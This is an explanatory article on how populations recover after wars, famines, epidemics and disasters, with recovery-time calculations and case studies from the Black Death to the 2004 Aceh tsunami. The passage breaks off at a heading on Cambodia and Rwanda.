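# Population recovery after mass-casualty events, and what it does and does not show about catastrophe

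## What counts as recovery after mass death

A population has recovered from a mass-casualty event when it returns to its earlier size or to its earlier path of growth. Mass-casualty events are wars, famines, epidemics, massacres and natural disasters that kill a noticeable share of a population within a few years. Most populations have regained their earlier size after such events, often within decades, though some took centuries and some never did. Demographers and economic historians study how populations recover, and philosophers are also interested because the record may bear on disasters larger than any so far.

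The Second World War, the usual example, killed something like 70 million people, about 3% of everyone alive in 1939, yet the war years are hard to find on a graph of world population. The United Nations' *Demographic Yearbook 1949-1950* (1950) put world population at 2,195 million in 1939 and 2,378 million in 1949, a gain of 183 million over a decade that included the war. Some writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have taken such graphs to show that even the worst disasters of the past made little difference to humanity's long-run course. Whether they are right affects how much people should fear a catastrophe that leaves survivors, and it depends a good deal on what counts as recovery.

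The Second World War barely shows in world population totals, partly because the population was growing fast enough to outweigh the deaths. It grew by about 1% a year in the 1930s, or some 22 million people a year, so the war's dead equalled roughly three years of growth, spread over six. On United Nations figures, growth slowed only slightly in the 1940s, to about 0.8% a year. The totals are also imprecise. The Yearbook calculates that if the figures were 5% out for regions with poor data and 3% out for regions with fair data, all in the same direction, the world total for 1949 would be wrong by 73 million, which is more than the war's entire death toll.

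### The basic terms

A population's growth rate is its yearly percentage change from births, deaths and migration, though migration doesn't affect the world total. According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), the world's growth rate averaged 0.04% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1700, peaked at 2.2% in 1962 and 1963, and has halved since. A loss of 3% equals three years' growth at the 1930s rate, but about 75 years' growth at the average rate before 1700. The Second World War doesn't show up on the graph partly because it happened when the population was growing much faster than it had for most of history.

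The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if she had children at each age as often as women of that age did in a given year. The world's rate fell from 5.3 in 1963 to about 2.2 in 2023. Replacement-level fertility is the total fertility rate at which each generation replaces itself. Where few children die, it is about 2.1. It is slightly more than the two children needed to replace the parents because slightly more boys than girls are born and a few girls die before they can become mothers. Where a third of girls die young, it is above three.

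Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected had the event not happened. Lost births are expected births that did not occur because couples were apart, starving, ill or dead, or chose to wait. The two are easily confused. In *Why did world population double from 1800 to 1938?*, Federico and Tena-Junguito (2023) assembled yearly population figures for 174 countries and territories, most of which kept no usable register of deaths. To estimate the toll of 1918 and 1919, they projected each population forward at its 1909–1913 growth rate and subtracted the actual population. The shortfall comes to about 39 million people worldwide. As they point out, this includes children who were never born, so, other errors aside, it is larger than a count of the dead would be.

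"Replacement" is similarly ambiguous. Demographers use it to mean fertility high enough for each generation to be as large as the last, while in ordinary speech births "replace" the dead once there have been enough of them to offset the death toll. If a population of one million settles at 900,000 after a disaster, replacement-level fertility will keep it at about 900,000, not return it to one million. A population with fertility below replacement level can keep growing for decades if it has many young adults.

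The everyday sense of recovery also makes it easy to count every birth as a replacement for someone killed in the disaster, when only births in excess of ordinary deaths make up the loss. Suppose a flood kills 40,000 people in a country of a million that has 40,000 births and 30,000 ordinary deaths a year. Since 30,000 of the births offset ordinary deaths, the population grows by only 10,000 a year. Replacing the flood's dead therefore takes about four years, rather than the one year you would get by counting all births.

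### Three standards of recovery

The least demanding standard is numerical recovery, in which the population returns to its size before the event. Trend recovery is stricter and requires the population to reach the size it would have had without the event. Recovery of composition is a return to the population's earlier make-up by age, sex, occupation, ethnic group or any other characteristic of interest.

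An invented case shows how much these measures of recovery can differ. An island has 1,000 people and grows by 1% a year. A war kills 100 of its 170 men aged 20 to 44. Suppose, optimistically, that the population of 900 survivors still grows at 1% a year. After eleven years there are 1,004 islanders, and numerical recovery is complete. Without the war there would have been 1,116, so the population is still 10% below its trend, and it will stay there unless it grows faster than 1% a year for a while. Its composition has not recovered either, because the island has replaced the men it lost with children under eleven. Among islanders aged 31 to 55, there are at most 70 men to about 170 women, and births since the war cannot close that gap.

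A similar gap between population and its earlier trend appeared on a world scale in the nineteenth century. Federico and Tena-Junguito estimate that the Taiping civil war, a rebellion against China's Qing dynasty, and the famines, epidemics and other revolts around it cut China's population from 439 million in 1852 to 358 million in 1871. World population fell from 1862 to 1866 and then resumed its rise. They calculate that if China had kept growing through the two decades of crisis as it had from 1830 to 1850, world population in 1938 would have been 2,429 million rather than 2,254 million. They found little of the faster growth after the crisis that would have closed such a gap. Chinese growth in the mid-1870s was only marginally above that of the 1840s, and not for long.

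Trend recovery is hard to judge because nobody can observe the trend a population would have followed without the disaster. The calculation for 1938 assumes that nothing else would have slowed China's growth in the 1850s and 1860s. If the country was already pressing on its food supply, as many historians have believed, some of the missing 175 million would have been missing anyway. Recovery of composition is also hard to judge, because nearly every member of a population dies and is replaced over eighty or ninety years even without a disaster, so no population fully regains its old composition. The standard is meaningful only if it specifies which features matter and to whom.

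### The largest events by share of the world killed

For *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, took death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters and divided each by the world population of the time. He found seventeen events that killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade, but warns that many of the historical numbers rest on guesswork. *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, finds that Wikipedia's tolls tend to be too high, in some cases by almost a factor of ten. The table compares Steinhardt's figures for some of the largest or best-known events with the range of other estimates. It also includes the Taiping war, which lasted too long for his list.

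| Event | Years | Share of world killed, per Steinhardt | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 27% | 10% to 44% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 15% | 0.6% to 24% |
| Taiping war and related crises | 1852–1871 | not listed | 6% to 7% (net fall in numbers) |
| An Lushan rebellion, China | 755–763 | 4.6% | very uncertain |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 3.1% | 2.6% to 3.7% |
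| Influenza pandemic | 1918–1920 | 2.2% | 0.9% to 10% |
| Great Famine, Europe | 1315–1317 | 1.7% | up to 1.9% |
| Famines in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–1879 | 1.2% | 0.6% to 0.9% for China alone |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 1.1% | about 0.9% |

The ranges for the two plagues are so wide that they are barely estimates. For the Black Death, the preferred figure in What We Owe the Future is 10% of the world's population, while the highest figure on Wikipedia is 44%. Saloni Dattani, who has written about why the toll is so hard to establish, reports that the plague killed around half the population of Europe. Estimates of the world's population before and after the plague also disagree. Among the historical series that the U.S. Census Bureau tabulates, Jean-Noël Biraben's falls from 443 million in 1340 to 374 million in 1400, a drop of 16%, while Colin McEvedy and Richard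 Jones's falls from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, a drop of 3%.

The death toll of the 1918 influenza is also uncertain. Spinney (2017) gives 50 to 100 million. The reference work 1914-1918-online gives some 50 million and puts that at 3 to 4% of the world population, although it is 2.7% of the 1.86 billion that Steinhardt uses. Federico and Tena-Junguito arrive at about 35 million, think it highly unlikely that the toll reached 40 million, and describe the figure of 100 million as "a highly speculative guess". But they put the range of error in their own world population total at 18.7% in 1800 and 12.4% in 1938, which exceeds the loss in every event in the table except the two plagues. Their series also shows world population falling in 1826 because of a sudden decline in China that matches no known disaster. Federico and Tena-Junguito (2025) revised the data in *Federico-Tena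 World Population Historical Database*, re-estimating the margins of error and leaving out the section on population shocks, so the earlier results on crises are best read as provisional.

### The choice of denominator

All the shares in the table are of the world's population, and they would change if measured against a different population. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, 0.3% of Americans, nearly 14% of the Soviet population, about 17% of Poland's and a quarter of the people of Belarus. It killed roughly six million of Europe's nine and a half million Jews, close to two in three. The atomic bomb killed perhaps 140,000 people in Hiroshima by the end of 1945, which was about 40% of the city's population, 0.2% of Japan's and 0.006% of the world's.

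Whether a population has recovered also depends on the area counted. Europe, including the whole of the Soviet Union, had 593 million people by 1949, up from 573 million in 1939, and the United Nations concluded that natural increase had more than made up for the war losses. But Eastern Europe's population had fallen from 292 million to 288 million. Growth in the west and south had offset the shortfall in the east, where most of the European dead had lived. A century earlier, the United Kingdom's total had similarly obscured the scale of Ireland's losses in the famine. The total fell about 2% between 1846 and 1851, from 28.0 to 27.4 million, while the population of Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom, fell from 8.3 million in 1845 to 6.3 million in 1852 through death and emigration.

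Federico and Tena-Junguito give the most extreme case. By the best estimates they could find, the Aboriginal population of Australia fell from 575,000 in 1815 to 74,000 in 1933, a loss of 87%. Over roughly the same period, the total population of Australia and New Zealand multiplied because settlers arrived and had children, so a count of everyone in the territory shows a boom. They also calculate that if the native peoples of all Oceania had grown by 0.5% a year from 1800 instead of declining, the world population in 1938 would have been 0.1% larger, a difference too small to see on a graph of world population, even though dozens of peoples were nearly destroyed.

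World totals hide many of the national declines in their dataset. World population fell in only eight of the 139 years, but 121 of the 174 countries and territories lost population at least once, and about 15% of all the yearly observations show a decline. More than four fifths of those years of decline belong to slumps that lasted over a decade, mostly in Africa, Oceania and the Caribbean. A list like Steinhardt's leaves these slumps out by design because it includes only fast events that killed 1% of humanity. That is reasonable for estimating how often something threatens the species, but world population is nearly always the wrong denominator for judging whether the people who suffered a disaster recovered from it.

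### Malthus and Mill on rapid recovery

Economists already knew two centuries ago that countries recover from mass death. Thomas Robert Malthus observed in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that the great London plague of the 1660s had left no perceptible trace after fifteen or twenty years, and that Flanders, though repeatedly fought over, was always as populous as ever after a few years of peace. Plague killed hundreds of thousands of people in Prussia and Lithuania in 1709 and 1710. According to the registers Malthus used, marriages in 1711 were about twice their earlier level and births outnumbered burials by three to one.

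Malthus attributed rapid recovery to population's constant tendency to grow faster than food. He thought people with plenty of land could double their numbers in 25 years, as they had in the American colonies, and that only want and its consequences held them back in settled countries. A plague kills people but leaves the fields intact, so each survivor has more land and earns more. Couples marry sooner, fewer children die, and the population grows until food is as scarce as before. On this view, recovery is fast because the land can still feed as many people as it did before the plague. By the same reasoning, a disaster that reduces how many people can be fed, by ruining the land or the means of working it, should leave the population permanently smaller.

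John Stuart Mill addressed a different question, how wealth recovers. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he described how an army can burn a country and carry off nearly everything movable, yet a few years later things are much as they were. Mill did not find this surprising, and he credited the Scottish minister and economist Thomas Chalmers with explaining it first. Most of a country's wealth is recent, because people use up nearly all of it within a short time and produce more. The inhabitants would therefore soon have used up what the enemy destroyed. They have to do the same work to replace it as in any other year, but with hardly anything to live on while they do it. Mill compared capital to a population, which lasts and grows although all its members die.

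Mill wrote that rapid repair "mainly depends on whether the country has been depopulated". The survivors also need enough food to keep working, their land, most of their durable buildings, and "the same skill and knowledge which they had before". Mill was therefore describing recovery from the loss of property by a population that survives, whereas Malthus described recovery from the loss of people and assumed that those who remained could still work the land. Mill did not specify how many people, or which ones, a country could lose before its recovery failed.

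## How long it takes to regain the old number

How long a population takes to regain its old size depends on the share of people it lost and how fast it grows afterwards. Historians know both only roughly for most old disasters, but rough figures are enough to distinguish losses that take years to make up from those that take centuries.

### The recovery-time formula

Call the old population N and the share killed m. The event leaves N(1 − m) people. If their number then grows at a steady rate r, after T years there are N(1 − m)e^(rT) of them. Setting that equal to N and solving for T gives

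T = ln(1/(1 − m)) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm and r is a decimal, so that 2% is 0.02.

If a country of ten million people loses a fifth of them but keeps growing by 2% a year, it returns to ten million in about 11 years. The 8 million survivors have to increase by a quarter. The natural logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223, and dividing that by 0.02 gives the number of years.

The table shows how many years a population takes to regain its old number for other losses and growth rates. The 0.04% column uses the world's average growth rate before 1700.

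| Share killed | 0.04% a year | 0.2% a year | 1% a year | 2% a year | Zero or negative growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 76 | 15 | 3 | 1.5 | never |
| 10% | 263 | 53 | 11 | 5 | never |
| 20% | 558 | 112 | 22 | 11 | never |
| 30% | 892 | 178 | 36 | 18 | never |
| 50% | 1,733 | 347 | 69 | 35 | never |
| 90% | 5,756 | 1,151 | 230 | 115 | never |

Dividing the share killed by the growth rate gives nearly the right recovery time for small losses but far too short a time for large ones, because the growth rate applies only to the survivors. A country that grows at 2% a year needs 35 years to recover from losing half its people and 115 years to recover from losing 90%. The division gives 25 and 45 years.

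The last column matters more than it used to, since many countries now have fertility below replacement level and will shrink without immigration. The first column uses the long-run average growth rate before 1700, 0.04% a year. At that rate, a population would have taken more than two and a half centuries to make up a loss of 10%, and the next plague or famine would usually have come first. Populations that recovered within decades must have grown much faster than this average for a while.

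The formula also assumes that growth resumes at its full rate as soon as the dying stops. If the country of ten million grew by only 1% a year for its first decade, because of hunger or continued fighting, and 2% after that, it would need 16 years instead of 11.

### The gap to trend

The country gets back to ten million people after 11 years, but without the disaster it would have had 12.5 million by then. As long as it grows at the old rate, it stays a fifth below its earlier trend, and the gap widens from 2 million people at the start to 3.6 million after thirty years.

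To return to its earlier trend in thirty years, the country needs to grow at 2.74% a year instead of 2%. The additional growth is 0.223/30, or 0.74 percentage points a year.

| | No disaster | Growth stays at 2% | Growth rises to 2.74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the event | 10.0 million | 8.0 million | 8.0 million |
| After 11 years | 12.5 million | 10.0 million | 10.9 million |
| After 30 years | 18.2 million | 14.6 million | 18.2 million |
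| Person-years lost by year 30 | none | 82 million | 39 million |

In a country that normally has 40 births and 20 deaths per thousand people a year, an extra 0.74 points of growth would require over 7 more births per thousand, nearly a fifth above normal, every year for thirty years. Closing the gap in five years would take about 85 births per thousand, far above any national birth rate on record, so a short baby boom can't close it alone.

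The bottom row of the table shows person-years lost, which is the gap between the actual population and its path without the event, added up over all years. In the simplest case, the shortfall of 2 million shrinks evenly to zero over 30 years, so it averages 1 million and the loss is 30 million person-years. With steady extra growth of 0.74 percentage points, the gap closes slowly at first, so the loss is 39 million. If growth never speeds up, the country has lost 25 million person-years by the time its population is back to 10 million and 82 million by year 30, and the total keeps rising.

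So the same 2 million deaths can produce very different losses depending on what happens next, and neither the death toll nor the date of numerical recovery shows the difference. But the measure combines the years the dead would have lived with the years that children never born would have lived. It also depends on the assumed trend, increasingly so the further ahead the sum runs.

A population growing fast enough may not fall at all. UN figures tabulated by Statistics Times (2025) put the world's deaths at 58 million in 2019, 64 million in 2020 and 70 million in 2021, the worst year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Births still exceeded deaths by 64 million in 2021, so the world had no old number to regain. It added only about 70 million people a year in 2022 and 2023, against 80 million in 2019. Births were already declining before the pandemic, which accounts for some of the difference, but the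 totals show no faster growth to make up for the deaths.

### Deaths divided by daily growth

After a disaster, somebody usually compares the death toll with the number of people the world adds each day. *Forever Trembling on the Brink (Of Numbers)* (2005), a post on the blog Deeshaa, did this within two weeks of the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004. It divided the toll reported at the time, 144,000, by India's yearly population growth of 14.4 million and got a hundredth of a year, or less than four days. Counting other countries' growth as well, it described the dead as "replaced in three days", before relief could reach the victims. It also said that every human is unique and that the calculation was about numbers alone.

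The post's estimate of three days is too long, even by its own method. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, puts the final toll at 227,899 killed or missing and presumed dead. Based on figures in Statistics Times, the world's births exceeded its deaths by about 228,500 a day in 2004, so the toll equals almost exactly one day's growth. The world's population now grows more slowly. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu 2023, since updated) gives 132 million births and 63 million deaths for 2025, a gain of about 189,000 a day. At that rate, replacing the same number of people would take 29 hours.

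On the UN's projections, if the wave killed the same number of people in 2050, the world would regain its old population in two days. In 2083 it would take five months, because the population would be growing more slowly. From 2084, when the UN expects deaths to exceed births, the population would never return to its old number.

The comparison is correct about the numerical recovery of the world population, and it rightly counts only births in excess of ordinary deaths. But the growth it treats as recovery would have happened anyway. Without the tsunami, the world would have had about 228,000 more people at the end of that day. A week later the population had grown by another 1.6 million, but it was still about 228,000 smaller than it would have been without the tsunami. Similarly, the country of ten million adds 2 million people in the 11 years after its disaster, but it would have added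 2.5 million without one.

The population returns to its earlier trend only if the disaster leads to births that would not otherwise have occurred, though fewer ordinary deaths than expected would also help. Dividing the death toll by the world's daily population growth does not show whether either happened. It also offsets a loss that fell mostly on one coast with births worldwide, although births elsewhere do not repopulate the villages of Aceh. More than 167,000 of the dead were in Indonesia.

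### When growth speeds up by itself

Malthus's account of how plague survivors had more land each gives a reason to expect more births. In the model economic historians have built on it, land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and wages fall as the population grows. The population stops growing at the size where wages are just high enough for births to equal deaths.

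The Malthusian model explains the puzzling 0.04% column. A population at its ceiling doesn't grow in normal times, so under the formula, with r = 0, it would never recover. In the model it recovers because the disaster raises r. Growth is fastest just after the deaths and slows as the population approaches its old size.

The speed of a Malthusian recovery depends on how strongly wages respond to population and how strongly population growth responds to wages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 1% fall in population raises wages by 0.5%, and that a 1% rise in wages adds 0.05 percentage points to yearly growth. The gap between the population and its trend then halves about every 28 years. Suppose also that in the country of ten million, new farmland and better methods raise the population ceiling by 2% a year, the country's normal growth rate. Losing a fifth of its people at first adds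 0.56 points to yearly growth, less than the 0.74 needed to return to trend in thirty years, and the extra growth shrinks as the gap closes. After thirty years the population is still 10% below trend. If the combined response were twice as strong, it would be 5% below. Even when the Malthusian mechanism works, recovery from a loss of this size can take a couple of generations.

The mechanism depends on several conditions that often don't hold. The land and the means of working it have to survive the disaster. In an industrial economy, land matters much less to wages, and fewer people also means fewer customers and specialists, so there is no general reason for the survivors to be richer. Even if they are, they may not have more children. *Do famines curb population growth?* (Our World in Data, 2018) notes that rising incomes and better health and education have gone together with smaller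 families, though the publisher now marks the article as outdated because newer famine data exist. The model's link from wages to births has reversed across much of the world, so there is little reason to expect a modern population to catch up this way.

The same article compares two famines with very different aftermaths. China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 2% and 5% of the population and reduced births by a similar number, leaving the population perhaps 4% to 10% below its previous course. Birth rates jumped as soon as the famine ended, offsetting much of the loss, and the article finds almost no discernible long-run effect on the population. Couples were probably having children they had put off, since the rebound came within a year or two, too soon for a Malthusian recovery driven by abundant land.

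Ireland's population kept falling after the famine of the 1840s, and by 1911 it was about half what it had been in 1841. The Malthusian model would predict catch-up growth, since far fewer people were left on the same land, but it assumes no migration. From 1851 to 1900, 4.18 million people emigrated, almost as many as the 4.56 million who died in Ireland. The excess of births over deaths was highest in the areas the famine had hit worst, as the model predicts, but the young left. Our World in Data attributes most of the later decline to economic opportunities abroad and other developments unrelated to the famine.

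### Simulated famines

Even where growth doesn't speed up afterward, a single famine may have little long-term effect on population size. In *Famines in Historical Perspective* (1985), Susan Watkins and Jane Menken used simulations to test whether famines could have held populations down over long periods. They concluded that to do so, famines would have had to be more frequent or more severe than the historical record suggests.

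The recovery-time formula shows why frequency is so important. A famine that kills 10% of a population growing at 0.5% a year sets it back 21 years, so such a famine would have to strike every 21 years, indefinitely, to stop the population growing. If it struck once a century, the population would still grow by almost half each century, net of the deaths. At 1% growth, the famines would have to come every 10 or 11 years to stop growth.

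Evidence from England supports the same conclusion. The economic historian Robert Fogel, whose figures Our World in Data cites, defined a crisis as a year with a death rate more than 10% above its 25-year average. He found that crisis mortality made up less than 5% of all deaths before 1800, and that its disappearance explained only 15% of the fall in mortality between the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Everyday disease killed far more people than the years of disaster did. Disasters were therefore unlikely to be the main limit on England's population, but these figures don't show that the population made up each loss.

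### Two billion deaths this century

Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems*, simulated much larger losses. The ecologists wanted to know whether anything could shrink the human population fast enough to relieve pressure on the environment. They started with the 2013 world population by age and applied age-specific death and birth rates year by year until 2100. With rates fixed at 2013 values, including a total fertility rate of 2.37, their model projects 9.23 billion people in 2050 and 10.42 billion in 2100.

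They then added mass deaths, each spread over five years:

| Scenario | Start of the deaths | World population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | none | 10.4 billion |
| About 500 million deaths, the same share as both world wars and the 1918 influenza together | 2056 | 9.9 to 10.4 billion |
| 2 billion deaths | 2056 | 8.4 billion |
| 6 billion deaths | 2041 | 5.1 billion |

Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook called it striking "just how little effect" mass-casualty events had on the final numbers in their population projections. Brook told Gizmodo that the world-war scenario "barely registered a blip".

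But in the scenario with 2 billion deaths, the population does not regain its old number by 2100. The catastrophe kills a fifth of the 9.95 billion people that the study gives for 2056, the same share as in the country of ten million. Some forty years later, the world has 8.4 billion people, which is still below the 2056 figure and 19% below the 10.4 billion in the run without a catastrophe. The gap to trend has hardly closed. If the shortfall stayed near 2 billion throughout, the loss would be around 80 billion person-years. "Little effect" here means that billions of people would still be alive, which is what matters for the study's environmental question.

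Bradshaw and Brook also assumed that fertility would double after the deaths ended, then decline in a straight line to its 2013 level by 2100. They modelled this on the baby boom of the 1950s and describe it as arbitrary and possibly exaggerated. Ordinary mortality doubles and declines in the same way, to represent lingering hunger and disease. Because the rise in fertility is an assumption, the simulation can't show that survivors of a catastrophe would have more children. Without that rise, the projected population in 2100 would be lower in every catastrophe scenario.

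The population's size also doesn't affect its birth or death rates in the model, so nothing like Malthus's mechanism operates. Survivors gain nothing from having more land, and they don't lose the ability to farm it if fuel, fertiliser or transport fails. Leaving out that loss could be the more serious omission after 6 billion deaths, which would leave perhaps one person in three alive. The simulation assumes, without testing, that survivors could keep producing food and raising children.

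Forecasts of population growth have also fallen since 2014. The United Nations (2024) projects about 10.2 billion people in 2100, 6% fewer than it expected a decade earlier and not far below the figure in the simulation without a catastrophe. But the UN now expects the population to peak in 2084 at just under 10.3 billion and then decline (Our World in Data, *Peak global population and other key findings*, 2024). In the simulation, it is still growing in 2100. A disaster near the end of the century would strike a world with little or no population growth, and that world would not regain its old number unless birth rates rose.

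### Whether past catastrophes left a mark on world growth

Ron Nielsen, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, has made the strongest claim for rapid recovery. In two papers from 2013, he argues that catastrophes in the first eighteen centuries AD barely disturbed the growth of world population, because a "regeneration mechanism" quickly repaired the damage. He disputes the idea that famines, plagues and wars kept the population stagnant before the industrial age.

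Nielsen (2013), in *Impacts of demographic catastrophes*, lists 31 events from AD 2 to 1896 that killed at least a million people each, and divides each death toll by the world population of the time. The toll was below 5% of the world population in 84% of cases, and below 1% in about half. He deliberately uses high estimates, which makes the small percentages more persuasive. These estimates may well be too high. Nielsen quotes Watkins and Menken's warning that recorded death rates "are largest when the supporting evidence is skimpiest", and his figure of 36 million dead for the An Lushan rebellion, for example, comes from Chinese censuses that broke down during the fighting.

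Nielsen is right that most disasters killed a small share of humanity, but he infers too much from this. He writes that losses of up to about 10% "can be ignored" because they are too small to show in the growth trajectory. He doesn't test this threshold or apply it consistently. Five events in his list exceed 10%, but he names only two, the An Lushan rebellion and the Black Death, as possible disturbances. He puts the death toll of the Plague of Justinian at 12.5% of the world's population in two years. At the average growth rate before 1700, the world would have needed more than three centuries to make up that loss.

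Nielsen (2013), in *No stagnation in the growth of population*, then looks for the disturbances on a graph of world population estimates from AD 1 to 1800. He finds one small dip, around a cluster of five events, from the Mongol conquests to the fall of China's Yuan dynasty, that he says killed 139 million people. That total includes 75 million for the Black Death, but in the text of his other paper he counts 25 million plague deaths for the same cluster.

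The graph is weak evidence that populations recovered quickly. By Nielsen's own account, the estimates lie within about 10% of their average, and for AD 1 the spread is about 30%. A loss of 5% or even 10% could therefore have lasted for centuries without showing on the graph. Many of the series also give only one figure every fifty or hundred years, and their compilers filled gaps in the evidence by assuming gradual change. A curve through such figures would look smooth whether or not populations had recovered quickly.

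Federico and Tena-Junguito calculate that China's nineteenth-century crisis left the world's population 175 million below its trend in 1938, a shortfall of about 7%. A gap of that size would go undetected within Nielsen's margin of 10%, even though it had lasted for more than sixty years.

His evidence for the regeneration mechanism is also indirect. He relies largely on a correlation between greater deprivation and faster population growth. Poor countries in recent times have had both higher death rates and much higher birth rates than rich ones, for reasons that include the timing of medical progress and of the move to smaller families. The correlation doesn't show that a given population grows faster after a catastrophe than it did before. Testing that requires tracking births and deaths in particular populations before, during and after a disaster.

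## How births respond to mass death

Births usually fall during a famine, war or epidemic, and often rise once it ends. Lee, Batyra and colleagues (2023), in *Human fertility after a disaster*, trace this observation to Jacques Bertillon, who studied the influenza pandemic of 1889–90. Births dropped nine or ten months after deaths peaked, rose above their expected level and then returned to it. Trend recovery depends on births that would not have happened without the disaster, and a count of births after a disaster can't show how many were of this kind.

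### Why births fall

*War, Humanitarian Crises, Population Displacement, and Fertility* (Hill 2004) groups the causes of wartime changes in births by whether they affect intercourse, conception or carrying a pregnancy to term. Wars mostly reduce intercourse, by separating couples and delaying marriages. In Sarajevo, deliveries fell from about 9,000 a year before the Bosnian war to about 2,000 in 1993 and 1994. Many husbands and wives were apart, and some pregnant women had left the city. Couples who were together also chose not to have children, and abortions rose from about one per live birth to at least two.

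Hunger makes it harder to conceive. Nine months after the Dutch famine of 1944–45, births were down by as much as two-thirds. The researchers who studied the records concluded that births fell because women had become less able to conceive, rather than because they had less sex or more miscarriages. After the Bangladesh famine of 1974–75, births in the rural area of Matlab fell by up to half. Field workers who recorded pregnancies during regular household visits saw no rise in miscarriages, which again suggests that there were fewer conceptions.

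Two refugee camps in Thailand show how much hunger can lower birth rates. Both took in Cambodians after the fall of the Khmer Rouge, the communist regime that ruled from 1975 to 1979. The camp whose residents came mainly from towns had 55 births per thousand people a year, while the camp whose residents were mostly poor and rural had 13. More than 80% of the women who arrived at the second camp had absent or abnormal periods, and Hill thinks they had almost certainly been severely malnourished. The camps' registers missed some births and the two populations differed in age, so the real gap may have been smaller.

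### Where the extra births come from

Some of the births in a rebound come from couples who put off a wedding or a baby until the danger passed. Births also catch up after a famine for a biological reason. Few women are pregnant or breastfeeding when food returns, so unusually many can conceive at the same time, even if nobody has decided to make up for lost years. Postponed births make up for births that didn't happen during the crisis, but they don't offset the deaths.

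Parents who lose a child may have another. This can happen without any decision, because breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, which can resume when a baby dies and breastfeeding stops. Parents can also choose to have another child. After the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, China, killed the only child of thousands of couples, the state helped some of the mothers conceive again.

People who lost no child may also have more children than they otherwise would. They may want to rebuild a village or maintain their ethnic group's share of the population, or may value family more after seeing so many people die. Demographers also describe "insurance" births, where parents have extra children in case some die. A single disaster should prompt these only if people expect another.

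The deaths of husbands and wives can raise or lower the number of births. Remarriage adds births when widows and widowers start new families, but those who stay single have fewer children than they would have had if their spouses had lived.

### Lost births and the rebound in China

In China's famine of 1959–61, the fall and rebound are visible in national figures. According to one reconstruction that Hill cites, the birth rate in 1960–61 was half its level in the early 1950s, and in 1962–63 it was about 10% above normal. China therefore lost roughly one full year of births in the first two years and made up a fifth of that loss in the next two. At the same pace, recovering all the lost births would have taken ten years, but birth rates declined steadily through the rest of the 1960s and the 1970s.

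The rebound looks even smaller when deaths are counted along with lost births. If the normal rate was around 40 births per thousand people, the lost births came to 4% of the population and the extra births to 0.8%. Another 2% to 5% of the population died, so by the end of 1963 extra births had made up only about a tenth of the combined loss. Other reconstructions would give different shares, but these figures don't support Our World in Data's description of the spike in births as largely offsetting the famine's effect. The famine is hard to see in China's long-run population mainly because the country was growing fast anyway.

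National figures also can't show what caused a rebound. After the Dutch famine, births rose above their earlier level in the places that had starved, but they also rose in comparison areas, so the famine can't have been the main reason. To isolate the effect of mass death, researchers need to compare exposed people with similar unexposed people, preferably using records made before the event.

### Aceh after the tsunami

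A household survey had covered the coast of Aceh, at the northern end of Sumatra, ten months before the tsunami of December 2004. Nobles, Frankenberg and Thomas (2014), in *The Effects of Mortality on Fertility*, used the survey and five yearly follow-ups to trace births to 6,363 women. They compared 92 communities where the tsunami killed people with 191 in the same districts where it killed no one. In the 92, it killed 29% of residents on average.

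| Total fertility rate | Communities with tsunami deaths | Communities without |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 2.18 | 2.74 |
| 2006–2009 | 2.67 | 2.52 |
| Change | +0.49 | −0.22 |

Fertility rose by 0.49 children per woman where people had died and fell by 0.22 where they had not, a difference of 0.71 (standard error 0.21). Nobles and colleagues left out 2005 because most babies born that year were conceived too early to be a response to the disaster.

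The figure of 0.71 is correct only if fertility in the stricken communities would otherwise have fallen as it did nearby, which is uncertain because the two groups started from quite different levels. The disaster also affected the comparison communities, where about a third of leaders said life had got worse, mostly because of food prices and lost work. The comparison therefore measures what the deaths added to a disruption that affected the whole coast. Even the unadjusted rise of 0.49 is large for a place where women had been having about two children each.

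Births may have fallen even though fertility rose, because the tsunami killed about a third of the women of childbearing age in the stricken communities. If the surviving women had 22% more children each, as the rates imply, yearly births would still have been almost a fifth below their earlier level, leaving aside newcomers and changes in the women's ages.

To find out who had the extra births, Nobles and colleagues compared women who had lived in the same community when the tsunami struck. Mothers who had lost a child were 10 percentage points more likely to give birth between 2006 and 2009 than mothers whose children had all survived. Among all the mothers, 27% had another baby in those years. The effect was about as large when the children who died were at least two, and so mostly past breastfeeding, which suggests that the parents chose to have another child. But the increase amounts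 to only one additional birth for every ten bereaved mothers, each of whom had lost at least one child.

Deaths in the community had a larger effect. For each additional 1% of residents killed, women who had been childless before the tsunami became 0.47 percentage points more likely to have a baby, relative to mothers whose children survived. Where 30% of residents died, that comes to 14 percentage points. The effect was more than twice as large for childless women aged 25 to 34. Bereaved mothers also had more births where more of their neighbours had died, but only if they had fewer than three children.

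Nobles and colleagues estimate that the tsunami deaths led to 9,500 extra births in four years. Women who had no children before the tsunami had 87% of these births and bereaved mothers had the other 13%, so most of the rebound did not come from parents replacing children they had lost.

Nobles and colleagues suggest that people wanted to rebuild their communities. They doubt the insurance motive, since no tsunami of this size had hit mainland Aceh for five centuries. Remarriage could also explain some of the pattern. Births outside marriage are almost unknown in Aceh, more men than women survived, and some of the men married younger women. A young woman in a badly hit village might have had a baby sooner because she wanted to help the village recover, or because a widower proposed. Nobles and colleagues accept that they can't cleanly separate the wish to marry from the wish for children.

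### Cambodia and Rwanda

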